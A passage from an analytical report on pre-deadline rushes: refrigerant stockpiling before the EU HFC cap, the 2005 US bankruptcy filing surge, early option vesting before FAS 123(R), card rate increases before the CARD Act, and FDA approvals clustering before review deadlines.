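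Part of this increase may have come from better reporting. The number of companies reporting bulk imports rose from 114 to 195, and the agency suggested that publicity about the quotas had alerted some firms to reporting duties they had missed. But if new reporters had caused most of the increase, the total would have stayed high. Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%* reports that bulk imports of all fluorinated gases were 40% lower in 2015 than in 2014. They were still roughly 15% above the 2013 level, so better reporting could account for a modest part of the increase.

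The first cap was also loose. The EU set it at average sales in 2009–12, about 181 million tonnes by the agency's figures, which was 7% more than companies had sold in 2013. Established importers had little reason to fear a shortage in 2015 and were probably storing gas for later years, when the cap would be tighter. New importers had a more urgent reason to stockpile, because they would receive only small quotas. The agency called 2014 an excellent opportunity for them to import as much as they could.

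This rush was larger than the two to four months of extra truck sales before 2007 but far smaller than the rush to lay keels. The rushes were larger where qualifying cost less. A haulier had to buy a whole truck that would age and compete for freight, an importer had to buy and store gas, and a shipyard had to assemble only a small fraction of a ship. The gains from qualifying also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of cost. But when qualifying is cheap, people can prepare for several years of future business at once.

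### Prices and compliance after the cap

The International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU* reported that the stockpile was thought to be why refrigerant prices had not risen as many experts had predicted. The stockpile probably helped keep prices down, but the cap was above the 2013 level and would have done little to raise them in its first year even without it.

Nobody seems to have measured how long the stock lasted. EFCTC (2016), a trade body for makers of these gases, said in February 2016 that much of it might still be available that year. That is plausible because the supply of newly produced and imported HFCs was nearly 12% higher in 2015 than in 2013, so users had little need to draw heavily on old stock. If they had used up the whole excess within two years, it would have covered more than a quarter of their needs at the 2013 level.

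The companies complied with the cap throughout. The European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2017* (2017) found that they placed 8% less on the market than the rules allowed in 2015, and 4% less in 2016. These figures do not count gas already in warehouses, so users could consume more than the cap without any importer exceeding it. EFCTC warned that large stockpiles could undermine the planned cuts and called for prompt checks. Its members had a commercial interest in the issue because cheap stored gas competed with the gas they sold under quota, but the concern was reasonable.

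A slump after the deadline is the usual sign of pull-forward, but it is a poor test here. Supply in 2015 fell sharply from 2014 but not below the level of earlier years. Under a shrinking cap, companies can keep selling up to their quotas and use the stored gas as well. To the extent that they do, the stockpile increases total gas use instead of only shifting purchases earlier. The increase would be at most a little over half a year's sales, spread over a fifteen-year phase-down. Despite the stockpile, EU emissions of fluorinated gases fell by 4% in 2015, the first decline in 15 years.

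Importers of air conditioners and other equipment stockpiled authorisations rather than gas. The cap did not cover gas inside imported equipment until 2017, when importers began to need authorisations from companies with quotas. By then they had built up a reserve of authorisations worth 22% of the whole 2017 cap, about twice what they used in a year, so they could go on importing for some time without competing for new quota.

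### The US phase-down of 2022

The United States gave a little over a year's notice of a similar rule. The president signed the law on December 27, 2020. It cuts production and consumption of HFCs to 15% of their baseline by 2036, according to EPA's *Overview of Requirements for Importers of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)* (2022). Since January 1, 2022, companies have needed allowances to produce or import HFCs. Importers needed none in 2021, so they had much the same reason to stockpile as European importers had in 2014.

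The size of any US rush is less clear. EPA's *2022 HFC Data Hub* covers allowances, production, consumption and companies' year-end stocks, but those stocks include normal inventory, as the unsold trucks at the end of 2006 did. An estimate would need to compare imports and stocks in 2021 with those of earlier years and allow for the pandemic's disruption in 2020. Without that comparison, the US case confirms that companies had an incentive to stockpile, but only the European case provides a measurement.

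## Bankruptcy filings before the 2005 US reform

People could escape a tougher US bankruptcy law in 2005 just by filing a petition before October 17. About 760,000 more households than usual filed in the seven months before that date, most of them in the last 16 days. Because the courts recorded the date of each filing, researchers can follow the rush week by week and see how much a rush can exaggerate the apparent effect of the law that caused it.

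### What the act changed

Americans who cannot pay their debts mostly choose between two procedures, named after chapters of the bankruptcy code. Under Chapter 7, debtors give up any assets that the law does not protect, and the court cancels most of their debts. Under Chapter 13, they keep their assets and repay part of what they owe over several years. Lenders had long complained that Chapter 7 let people escape debts they could afford to repay.

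The Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act introduced a means test. Most people who earned more than their state's median income and had at least about $100 a month left after allowed expenses could no longer use Chapter 7. Those who used Chapter 13 instead had to hand over all their disposable income for five years. Everyone who filed had to take two courses on managing money and produce more documents, and lawyers became liable for errors in the paperwork. *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform* (Gross, Kluender and colleagues, 2020; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021) reports that the average cost of filing rose from $868 to $1,309 under Chapter 7 and from $2,260 to $2,861 under Chapter 13.

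President George W. Bush signed the act on April 20, 2005. Most of it took effect 180 days later and did not apply to cases begun before then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Effective Dates of the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act* (2005). Debtors could therefore keep most of the old rules by filing before that date, even if the courts dealt with their cases afterwards. Congress gave no such notice for new limits on how much home equity debtors could shield from creditors, which applied from the day of the signing.

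Congress had passed an earlier version of the reform in 2000, but President Clinton refused to sign it, and supporters had reintroduced it in every Congress since. Yet filings in the first quarter of 2005 were slightly lower than a year earlier. They began to climb only around the time the Senate passed the bill on March 10, which suggests that, despite years of debate, few people rushed to file before the law looked certain.

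### The course of the rush

Filings rose gradually at first. In the second quarter of 2005 they were 11% higher than a year earlier, and in the third quarter 37% higher, according to figures in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Bankruptcy Filings Up In Calendar Year 2008* (2009). Carpenter reported in the Associated Press article *Law change spurs surge in filings* that they averaged more than 9,000 a day in the first half of September, about 50% above the previous year's average. The research firm Lundquist Consulting counted 68,387 filings in the week to October 1 and 102,863 in the week to October 8, according to CNN/Money.

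The courts received about 625,000 filings in the first 16 days of October 2005, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Implementation of BAPCPA*. Filings almost stopped after the deadline. Consumers made 619,588 filings in October and 13,643 in November (Cashell, Jickling and Negley, 2007, *Preliminary Observations on the Impact of the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act*).

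In 2004 people and businesses filed 1,597,462 cases, or about 133,000 a month. At that rate, 16 days would bring about 70,000. The excess in early October 2005 was therefore about 555,000, or 4.2 months of normal filings. Over the whole of October, the excess in consumer filings was smaller, at 3.8 months' worth, because there were very few filings in the second half of the month.

Gross and colleagues estimate that there were 762,192 extra filings over the whole notice period, which started in March. That equals 5.8 months of normal activity, more than the two to four months of extra truck sales before 2007 and a little less than the stockpile of refrigerant gas in 2014. Annual totals hide part of the rush because the slump in filings began before the year ended. The courts recorded 2,078,415 filings in 2005, only 3.6 months' worth more than in 2004.

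Lundquist expected more than 200,000 filings in the week to October 15. He assumed the rush would accelerate, since another increase like the previous week's would have meant about 155,000. Gross and colleagues counted 427,947 in the week from October 10. Their sample of courts handled about 88% of national filings, so the national total was probably near 486,000, well over twice Lundquist's figure. Unlike his, their week included Sunday, October 16, the last day to file under the old law, but one day is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

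Forecasters can use factory capacity to cap their estimates of truck sales, but bankruptcy filings had no such limit. Many lawyers filed electronically, and a petition counted once a court received it. Many debtors also had little to lose by waiting, which gave them time to raise the lawyer's fee or hope for better luck. Both conditions favour a rush that comes very late and is hard to size, even a week before the deadline.

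### Lawyers and their advertisements

Bankruptcy lawyers follow Congress more closely than most people with unpaid bills do. Carpenter describes lawyers across the country using television commercials, print advertisements and mailings to urge people to file before the law changed. Chris Szurgot, a maintenance worker near Chicago, had $50,000 in medical bills and an income of about half that. He earned too little for the means test to affect him, but the commercials prompted him to call a lawyer in case he lost his chance to file.

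The lawyers had their own reasons to hurry. The rush brought them clients, and some were thinking of leaving the field once the new duties took effect. They also expected the law to make bankruptcy much more expensive. John Penn, president of the American Bankruptcy Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and others in the field, told CNN/Money that lawyers might raise their fees, then $1,500 to $3,500, by 75% to 100%. A client who believed this would have expected to save more than $1,000 by filing early. The average cost actually rose by $441 under Chapter 7 and $601 under Chapter 13. People decide whether to hurry based on what they expect to save, and much of that expectation came from the lawyers selling early filings.

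The means test alone cannot explain the size of the rush. Penn thought it would catch 5% to 10% of Chapter 7 filers. An Associated Press summary printed with Carpenter's article estimated that the change would affect 30,000 to 210,000 people a year. Even 210,000 is less than a third of the extra filings. The rest must have come from people who wanted to avoid the added cost and paperwork, or who thought the law would affect them more than it did.

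The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Great Bankruptcy Rush of 2005 and its Aftermath*, a study of Texas, offers some evidence of the latter. Court staff there described people who filed despite having no creditors. The study's author saw several debtors without lawyers ask to withdraw their cases because they had never needed to file, and thought some people believed Congress had abolished consumer bankruptcy altogether. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have measured how many filings the advertising caused.

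The rush still followed the real incentives fairly closely. The law mainly threatened access to Chapter 7, and in Texas, Chapter 7 cases in the six months before the date were 154% higher than a year earlier, while Chapter 13 cases rose by only about a tenth. States also differed in line with these incentives. Cashell and colleagues list the ten states where Chapter 13 was most common in 2002 and the ten where it was rarest. According to the state figures in Carpenter's article, total filings from March to mid-September rose by an average of 7% in the first group and 24% in the second, where debtors relied almost entirely on Chapter 7 and had more to lose. Advertising alone could explain this difference only if lawyers advertised more in the second group, which they may well have done.

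### How the courts coped

The courts had to prepare for the new law while handling a surge of cases under the old one. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the committee responsible for bankruptcy rules completed in six months a process that would normally take years. It issued interim rules and new forms, and the courts' administrators updated the filing software. Many courts warned lawyers not to wait until the last day to file. Some had queues around the block, and the clerk's office in Miami planned to open for three hours on the final Sunday.

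The Institute judged that the courts were exceptionally well prepared. Many of its members had helped prepare them, so it had reason to judge them favorably, but the courts did take in more than a third of a normal year's cases in 16 days. They could do so because the harder work came later, when officials called trustees had to question the debtors. Even in September, one trustee in Chicago was due to hear 66 cases in one day. An agency that had to judge each application before the deadline would have had a much harder time.

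### How much of the rush was pull-forward

Gross and colleagues estimated the counterfactual from weekly filings between January 2004 and March 10, 2005, the day the Senate passed the bill. Their equation is

filings in week t = γt + τₘ + εₜ

where γ is a steady weekly trend, τₘ is an adjustment for the calendar month and εₜ is whatever remains unexplained. They extended this prediction to the end of 2007 and subtracted it from the actual filings. The paper's *Online Appendix* (2020) gives the results in blocks of 30 weeks, except for the last, which covers 24.

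| Period ending | Predicted filings | Actual minus predicted | As a share of predicted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | 911,656 | +762,192 | +84% | +762,192 |
| May 2006 | 879,729 | −656,283 | −75% | +105,909 |
| December 2006 | 857,796 | −481,442 | −56% | −375,533 |
| July 2007 | 889,823 | −445,607 | −50% | −821,140 |
| December 2007 | 659,619 | −256,539 | −39% | −1,077,679 |

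By July 2006 the drop in filings after the reform had offset the rush before it, and by the end of 2007 there had been about a million fewer filings than predicted. The baseline for these figures uses only 14 months of data. Most calendar months occur only once in that period, so the trend depends heavily on how early 2005 compared with early 2004, though starting the data in 2002 gives almost the same total. Across all the versions in the appendix, the net reduction ranges from about 860,000 to 1.64 million. The highest figures come from fitting the trend up to April 2005, which includes some of the early rush in the baseline.

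Because the law also had a lasting effect, the simple subtraction for added activity fails here, giving a meaningless minus 1.1 million.

A slightly longer formula can separate the filings that people moved forward from those that the law deterred. Suppose the law deters a share d of all filings, and that it would have deterred the same share of the people who rushed. If N is the number of filings predicted after the date and P the number pulled forward, then

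shortfall = d × N + (1 − d) × P

The last term is smaller than P because the new law would have deterred some of the early filers anyway, and the first term already counts them. In the 60 weeks after the date, N was about 1.74 million and the shortfall about 1.14 million. If d is 50%, as the figures for the first half of 2007 suggest, P is about 540,000, or 70% of the rush. If d is 39%, as in the second half of 2007, P is about 756,000, almost the whole rush.

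Both results assume that the law deterred the same share of people in 2006 as in 2007. It may have deterred more at first, while lawyers were learning the new rules and some debtors still thought they could no longer file for bankruptcy. If d was 60% for those 60 weeks, P falls to about 240,000, less than a third of the rush. Pull-forward probably still made up most of the rush, as Penn's account of clients who would otherwise have filed later in the year suggests, but we cannot determine the share from these data.

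Gross and colleagues reason that the rushed filings must have been worth a good deal to the filers, because someone who goes through Chapter 7 must wait years before using it again. This reasoning is sound for well-informed debtors but less convincing for those who misunderstood the law, and the accounts from Texas suggest that some did.

### Why before-and-after comparisons exaggerate the law's effect

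When the courts released their figures for 2006, the headline announced that filings had plunged. They had fallen from 2,078,415 to 617,660, or by 70%, to the lowest annual total since 1988, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *2006 Bankruptcies Fall to Lowest Levels Since 1980s* (2007). The bankruptcy blog Credit Slips (2007) called the comparison misleading, and complained that it suited the law's supporters, who had said that the system was full of people who did not need it. (Cashell and colleagues put the 2006 total at less than a quarter of the 2005 one, but their own table gives 29%.)

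The rush distorts this comparison by both raising the "before" figure and lowering the "after" one. If filings are normally 1.6 million a year, and 480,000 people file in the year before a law takes effect instead of the year after, the totals are 2.08 million and 1.12 million. Filings appear to fall by 46%, even though the law prevented none.

The real figures show how much the answer depends on the periods chosen.

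| Comparison | Fall in filings |
|---|---|
| 30 weeks after the date with the 30 weeks before | 87% |
| 2006 with 2005 | 70% |
| 2006 with 2004 | 61% |
| 2007 with 2004 | 47% |
| December 2006 to July 2007 with Gross and colleagues' prediction | 50% |

Comparing 2004 with 2007 avoids the filings inflated by the rush and most of the drop in filings that followed it. Filings in 2008 were only 30% below those of 2004, but by then a recession was pushing people into bankruptcy, so that comparison probably understates the law's effect.

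Weller, Morzuch and Logan (2008), in *Desperate vs. Deadbeat*, treated all 2005 filings above the late-2004 level as pulled forward from 2006 and 2007. They moved these filings into those two years, spreading them so that the rate was constant across both. The corrected rate was about 60% of the 2004 level. The same correction with annual totals gives about 975,000 filings a year, or 61% of the 2004 level. This implies a lasting fall of about 40%, somewhat less than Gross and colleagues' figure of roughly 50%. The correction assumes that filings would have stayed level without the law and that all the filings in the rush would otherwise have come later. If some would never have been made, moving them into later years understates the law's effect.

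The rush also distorted the evidence on whether the law steered people into Chapter 13 repayment plans, as Congress intended. Chapter 13's share of all filings rose from 28% in 2004 to 41% in 2006, but the number of Chapter 13 cases fell from 449,129 to 251,179. The share rose because Chapter 7 filings fell even further, partly because so many people had already used Chapter 7 in 2005. Albanesi and Nosal, in *Insolvency after the 2005 Bankruptcy Reform*, followed people's credit records and found a permanent 50% fall in Chapter 7 filings, a permanent 25% rise in insolvency, and no effect on Chapter 13. They conclude that many people could not afford the higher cost of filing.

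Gross and colleagues likewise found no sign that the law had mainly deterred people with high incomes. The incomes of the areas where filers lived hardly changed between 2004 and 2007. The researchers also found that, for uninsured Californians, a hospital admission raised the chance of filing for bankruptcy within two years by 1.5 percentage points before the reform and by only 0.4 afterwards. To keep the rush from inflating the earlier figure, they used only patients admitted by the end of 2004. This helps, though patients from 2004 could still have joined the rush within the two years.

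Borrowers got lower interest rates in return. For each percentage point by which the law cut a group's risk of bankruptcy, the rates on credit card offers to that group fell by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Rates began to fall soon after Congress passed the act, months before it took effect. Courts often refuse to cancel debts that people run up just before filing, so lenders could already expect that few new customers would escape their debts under the old law.

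## Company decisions before new option accounting and credit card rules

Some households that rushed to file for bankruptcy in 2005 were responding to lawyers' television commercials, but large companies have their own lawyers and accountants, who follow a new rule from its first draft. Two financial rules in the same decade gave these companies a reason to act early. One was an accounting standard that required them to deduct the cost of employee stock options from profit, and about 900 companies avoided part of this charge by changing when the options vested. The other was a consumer law that limited interest rate increases on credit cards. Card rates rose before it took effect, but a deep recession makes it much harder to tell how much of the rise came from companies acting ahead of the law.

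### How early vesting avoided the charge

Stock options let employees buy their company's shares at a fixed price once the options vest, which usually takes several years. Under the old accounting rules, a company's expense was the amount by which the share price exceeded the fixed price on the day it granted the option. Most companies set the two prices equal, so they reported no expense. From 1995, companies had to disclose the options' fair value, an estimate of what they were worth, but could do so in a footnote.

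The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting standards, proposed in March 2004 that companies deduct this fair value from profit. It issued the final standard, FAS 123(R), in December. Companies would spread the cost of each option over its vesting period. The standard also covered older options, except those that had vested by the effective date. A company's board could therefore qualify older options for the exemption by letting them vest early.

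Suppose a company grants 300,000 options at the end of 2003, each with an exercise price of $20 and a fair value of $8. They vest in three equal yearly parts, so their $2.4 million total value is spread at $800,000 a year. Under the new standard, the company must deduct $800,000 from its 2006 profit for the last 100,000 options. If the board lets those options vest by December 31, 2005, the $800,000 appears only in a footnote.

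The accounting charge for vesting options early depends on the share price. At $15 a share, an option to buy at $20 is "underwater", meaning that using it would lose money, and the old rules impose no charge for vesting it early. At $23, each option would bring a gain of $3, and the company would have to record an expense of $300,000 at once. Vesting early doesn't change the company's cash in either case. The company does lose some hold over its employees, who no longer have to stay until 2006 to keep the options, but underwater options give them little reason to stay anyway.

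### The number of companies and the amount avoided

According to CFO magazine, the investment bank Bear Stearns counted 102 companies that had done this by early April 2005, avoiding more than $1 billion of expense, and expected more to follow. Compliance Week reported that the count had reached 749 by early 2006, including the computer maker Dell. Accounting Today's *Study* gives a later Bear Stearns total of more than 900 companies and $8 billion.

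Other counts of companies are similar, but the amounts differ. The analyst Jack Ciesielski found 887 companies and $6 billion, according to NCEO's *887 Companies Accelerated Options Vesting* (2006). Balsam, Reitenga and Yin's *Option Acceleration in Response to SFAS No. 123(R)* (2008) found 958 companies by the end of February 2006, which avoided an average of $11.3 million each before tax. That implies a total of about $10.8 billion, or $8 billion after tax, so tax treatment may explain some of the difference. Many companies also did not publish the amount, so analysts had to estimate it.

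Nearly all of this was excess activity. Before the rush, companies had sometimes vested options early, usually because of a merger or an employee's departure. *Accelerated Vesting of Employee Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123‐R* (Choudhary, Rajgopal and Venkatachalam, 2009), the main study of the episode, covers decisions from March 2004 to November 2005. In a 2006 working paper by Choudhary and colleagues, which excluded the routine cases, the first decision made in response to the standard came in July 2004. Because the normal level was close to zero, it would be meaningless to convert the rush into months of normal activity.

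Almost the only change to vesting was its timing, since most of the options would have vested within a few years anyway. But companies that acted early permanently avoided recording the expense. They reported higher profits in the first years under the standard, until new grants replaced the exempt ones, so comparing their profits before and after it took effect would understate its impact. Balsam, O'Keefe and Wiedemer also report that many companies that had relied heavily on options were granting fewer of them or shortening their terms.

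### Which companies acted, and how investors responded

Choudhary and colleagues compared 355 companies that vested options early with 665 that did not. Companies with more underwater options and more expense to avoid were more likely to vest early. Technology companies made up 40% of those that vested early and 16% of those that did not. Only 1% of the early vesters had already chosen to deduct the fair value of options from profit, compared with 19% of the others. *Accelerated Vesting of Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R* (Venkatachalam, Rajgopal and Choudhary, 2008), a summary of the study, reports that early vesting raised the median company's earnings by about 4%. The average increase was 23%, probably because some companies had very small profits, which the saving raised by a large percentage.

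Some companies said they wanted to improve morale or keep employees. The working paper found little support for this explanation. Poor share performance should make employees harder to keep, but it did little to predict which companies acted. Most announcements, 286 of 366, mentioned eliminating the accounting expense.

Early vesting was also more common where the top five executives held more options. It was less common where pension funds or other large shareholders, many of whom disliked changes to option terms, owned more of the company. This pattern suggests that executives cared about reported profit partly for their own benefit, although the study's data don't show their motives directly.

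Share prices fell by an average of about 1%, adjusted for market movements, in the five days around an announcement. They fell more at companies where top executives held more options. This small fall could reflect either distrust of the managers or employees' weaker incentive to stay. But it does not support the view of several boards that higher reported earnings would benefit shareholders.

Some companies may also have picked the vesting date after the fact, though the evidence is circumstantial. Shares fell by 1.7% in the 20 days before the stated date and rose by 1.4% in the 20 days after. A low share price leaves more options underwater, which avoids an immediate charge. About two-thirds of the decisions reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, at least six days after the stated date, which left companies time to choose a favourable date.

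Ladika and Sautner (2014), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied more than 700 companies that vested executives' options early. They found that early vesting also gave executives more short-term incentives and led them to cut investment. It took little more than a board resolution, but it may have cost shareholders more than the accounting gain was worth.

### A loophole the standard-setter had considered

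FASB had a chance to prevent this rush. In October 2004 its staff expected companies to vest options early, and proposed treating early vesting of underwater options as having no substance, so that companies would have to keep deducting the cost over the original period. The board rejected the proposal by four votes to three. Few companies had vested options early by then, and the number began to climb in November.

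In April 2005 the SEC postponed the standard for most public companies from the middle of 2005 to the start of 2006. Most of the decisions came after that. The extra time probably allowed more companies to act, but some that acted in the autumn would otherwise have acted in the spring, so the effect of the delay is unclear. An SEC accounting official told Compliance Week that the number of companies was not a surprise.

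### The CARD Act's nine-month gap

Before 2010, US credit card issuers could raise the interest rate on money that a customer had already borrowed. In a speech on the *Credit Card Rate Freeze Act of 2009*, Senator Charles Schumer gave the example of a family that owes $4,000 at 7% and suddenly has to pay 23%. That would add $640 a year in interest.

President Obama signed the Credit CARD Act on May 22, 2009. From February 22, 2010, it generally let issuers raise the rate on an existing balance only if the customer was at least 60 days late. Issuers could usually keep increases they had made earlier, but from August 2010 they had to review them and lower the rate where the reasons for an increase no longer applied.

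To qualify, an issuer therefore had to put an increase into effect before February 22, 2010. From August 20, 2009, issuers had to give 45 days' notice of any increase, so the last day to announce one was about January 8. Sending notices is cheap, but an issuer that raised its charges risked losing customers and angering Congress.

Issuers had more than nine months' warning. Jambulapati and Stavins (2013), in *The Credit CARD Act of 2009*, note that the Federal Reserve had proposed similar limits in May 2008 and adopted them that December, to take effect on July 1, 2010. The Act replaced those rules and brought the date forward by more than four months. A rush could therefore have begun before Congress passed the Act, and a study that starts in May 2009 would treat the early part as normal.

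### What happened to interest rates

Credit card rates rose in 2009 by every available measure. Jambulapati and Stavins report the average rate, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Still Waiting* gives the rates that the 12 largest bank issuers advertised online. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published industry data on existing accounts and new offers in its *CARD Act Conference*.

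| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Average card rate | Recession low to early 2010 | 12% to just over 14% |
| Existing accounts, adjusted for the prime rate | 2008 to 2009 | up 2.4 percentage points |
| New offers by mail | 2008 to 2009 | up 2.6 percentage points |
| Median lowest advertised rate | December 2008 to July 2009 | 9.99% to 12.24% |
| Median highest advertised rate | December 2008 to July 2009 | 15.99% to 17.99% |

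None of these figures isolates the increases that issuers imposed on existing balances between May 2009 and February 2010. Pew's comparison covers only advertised rates, and five of its seven months came before the law was signed. The figure for existing accounts is adjusted for a fall in the prime rate, a benchmark for bank lending. A card whose rate stayed at 14% while the prime rate fell would therefore presumably count as an increase, even though the cardholder paid no more.

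Members of Congress used the figures carelessly. In the House debate, Representative Carolyn Maloney said that rates had risen on 90% of card debt since the signing. In Pew's report, 90% was roughly the share of card debt that the 12 surveyed banks controlled.

The most useful number would be the share of accounts on which issuers raised rates during the nine months. According to the CFPB, a study by the regulator of national banks found that issuers raised rates on about 15% of accounts per year before the Act and on less than 2% afterwards. At the earlier pace, issuers would have raised rates on about 11% of accounts in nine months without any rush. Pew's estimate for 2007–08, nearly a quarter of accounts in a year, implies about 18%. The normal level is therefore uncertain, and the data do not show how far issuers exceeded it.

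In a Credit.com survey reported in ABC News' *Tricks, Not Treats*, 45% of respondents said card companies had raised their rates or taken other steps over several months. The survey is weak evidence because it combined several kinds of change and the site's users may have been unusually concerned about credit.

Jambulapati and Stavins used credit records for 5% of Americans with a credit history to look for a rush of account closures. Closures peaked in early 2009, soon after the Federal Reserve adopted its rules, but the peak also followed the financial panic of late 2008, so it is hard to attribute to the rules. Closures were no higher than expected between the signing of the Act and its effective date. In a separate household survey, people reported more cuts to their credit limits around that nine-month period than later. But the Act left issuers largely free to cut limits after February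 2010, so they had little reason to hurry those cuts.

### Credit losses as a competing explanation

Issuers and their defenders said that the recession had made lending riskier. The share of card debt that issuers wrote off as uncollectable rose from 5.1% to 10.8%, according to the CFPB's *CARD Act Report* (2013). That increase of 5.7 percentage points was more than twice the rise in average rates, so higher rates covered less than half of the extra losses. Issuers would therefore have had good reason to raise rates without a new law.

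The similar rise in rates on new offers also supports this explanation, because an issuer that only wanted to beat the ban would have concentrated on existing accounts. But the Act also gave issuers a reason to charge new customers more, because raising those customers' rates later would be harder. Higher rates set for that reason would be a lasting effect of the law rather than a rush.

Credit losses and the deadline could also have both led issuers to raise rates early. Before the Act, an issuer worried about losses could wait to see which customers looked likely to fall behind. From February 2010, it could raise the rate on an existing balance only after the customer had missed two payments. Issuers worried about losses therefore had a reason to raise rates before the deadline, even for customers who had always paid on time. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee,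 asked what risk could justify charging those customers more for money they had already borrowed.

Some evidence suggests that issuers did respond to the law. In an October 2009 Federal Reserve survey, banks reported that they had tightened many card terms, or expected to, because of the Act. *Jury's Still Out on CARD Act*, an industry commentary in American Banker, said that issuers made pricing decisions before the effective date because of the coming ban, and that the industry widely understood this. The commentary argued that the Act had raised prices, which was a reason to emphasise the point.

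A better test, suggested by the CFPB, would compare interest rates on existing consumer balances with those on small business credit cards, which the recession also affected but the Act did not cover. If the consumer rates rose more before February 2010, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the size of the rush, provided that losses on the two kinds of card moved together. Without this comparison, the evidence supports a rush of unknown size, which probably accounted for only part of the two-point rise in average rates.

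Pew found that credit card interest rates had stabilised by January 2011, after the new rules took effect (*Two Years After Credit CARD Act, Pew Finds Interest Rates and Other*). According to the CFPB's conference summary, borrowers actually paid an average rate of 12.3% in the third quarter of 2010, less than in the same quarter of 2007. Before the Act, penalty rates and fees had made borrowing cost more than the advertised rates implied.

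### The attempt to bring the date forward

Some legislators had expected a rush. Maloney's original bill would have taken effect 90 days after it became law, but other members wanted to give issuers more time to change their systems. On April 30, 2009, Representative Barbara Lee withdrew an amendment that would have restored the 90 days. She recalled in the Congressional Record's *Expedited CARD Reform for Consumers Act of 2009* (2009) that she did so after Frank promised to move the date up if banks used the extra time to get in "some last licks".

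The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that by July Schumer was asking the Federal Reserve to use its emergency powers to limit rate increases. In the autumn, Maloney and Frank brought a bill to the House floor that would move the main date to December 1, 2009, but keep the February date for banks with fewer than two million cards. Opponents replied that the Act was making credit scarcer and that an earlier date would make this worse. They also quoted Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke's warning that issuers needed enough time for an orderly transition.

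The House passed the bill on November 4 by 331 votes to 92. That left 27 days before the proposed date. Issuers could not have started a second rush in that time, because they had to give 45 days' notice of any increase.

Two proposals would have rewarded issuers that did not worsen customers' terms. Representatives Carolyn McCarthy and Betsy Markey wanted to let issuers that froze their rates keep the February date for one of the Act's more complicated requirements, which covered how to divide customers' payments between balances. Representative Rush Holt's proposal, which was not part of the bill, would have let issuers keep the whole original timetable if they had not worsened terms since the signing, or if they reversed the changes. An issuer would then have had to weigh the income from each increase against the cost of complying sooner.

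In the Senate, Christopher Dodd proposed freezing rates on existing balances until the Act took effect. On November 18 he asked for unanimous consent to proceed, but Thad Cochran objected on behalf of several Republicans. HuffPost reported that the Senate's schedule left no time for a longer fight. The House bill never became law. It went to a Senate committee on December 23, three weeks after the effective date it was meant to set, according to LegiScan's *Expedited CARD Reform for Consumers Act of 2009* (2009).

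### Why the outcomes differed

Before both rules took effect, companies could gain simply by making a decision on paper, whereas the need for factories or fuel had limited earlier rushes. The two cases differed mainly in who bore the cost. Employees lost nothing when their options vested early, and shareholders saw only a small fall in the share price. Rate increases took money from customers, who could complain to Congress or move their debt elsewhere. One bank quoted by ABC News had responded to such concerns with a promise about repricing accounts before the effective date.

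The rush to vest options early is easier for researchers to measure than the rush to raise credit card rates. Companies announced each early vesting decision, usually gave the accounting rule as the reason, and had rarely done anything similar before. Card issuers had raised rates on millions of accounts in ordinary years and could point to real losses in 2009, so it is harder to tell which increases were due to the new rules.

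The attempts to stop the two rushes also came at different stages. FASB voted on the loophole in its rule more than a year before most companies had to comply, when few of them had used it. One more vote for the staff's proposal would have removed the gain from vesting underwater options early. The House voted more than five months after the CARD Act became law, when issuers had already raised many rates. Even if the Senate had agreed, those increases would have stayed in place until issuers reviewed them.

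## Drug approvals just before US review deadlines

In the earlier cases, companies and households rushed, but a decision deadline can also make officials rush. The most studied example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has had target dates for its decisions on new drugs since 1992. The FDA clearly approves more drugs just before those dates, but researchers have disagreed since 2008 about whether those drugs are less safe.

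### Fees in exchange for review goals

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that FDA took too long to approve drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was meant to speed it up. Companies pay FDA a fee towards the cost of reviewing their drugs, and in return FDA uses the money to hire staff and aims to decide on most applications by a set date. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) reports that FDA's drug review centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

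The first goals, which FDA had to meet by 1997, were to decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six months. Priority review is for drugs that significantly improve on existing treatments or have no satisfactory alternative. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard goal to 10 months, and FDA had until 2002 to meet it for 90% of standard applications.

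FDA can meet a goal by either approving or rejecting a drug. If it misses the date, the drug is not approved automatically and the review continues, but the late decision counts against the 90% target. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, so a poor record could cost FDA tens of millions of dollars for staff. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who led the main studies of these deadlines, says in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* that missing any one date mainly hurts FDA's reputation, because investors, analysts and patient groups criticise it.

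A simple model shows why this arrangement could affect quality. Suppose that studying a drug for another month would prevent harm worth B, and that the delay would cost c. Without a deadline, officials keep studying as long as B > c. If the extra month would take them past the goal date, they continue only if

B > c + K

where K is the cost to FDA of missing the date. If B lies between c and c + K, officials approve the drug at the deadline although they would otherwise have studied it for longer. Once the date has passed, FDA has already paid K, and officials go back to comparing B with c. One would therefore expect many approvals just before the date, fewer just after it, and some hasty decisions among the early ones.

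The penalty for missing a deadline, K, should be small while the FDA is comfortably meeting its target, which lets it miss one deadline in ten, and larger when it has nearly used up that allowance. In a more elaborate model by Carpenter and Justin Grimmer, doubling the penalty for lateness can increase the resulting error fourfold or more.

### The 2008 study and FDA's reply

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied new molecular entities, drugs whose active ingredient the FDA had never approved, from 1950 to 2005. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that an event happens in a given month if it has not happened already. After 1992, approvals bunched in the last two months before the deadline, a pattern absent in the previous four decades. According to Harvard Magazine, the FDA was 2.7 times as likely to approve a drug in those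 two months as in the two months after the deadline.

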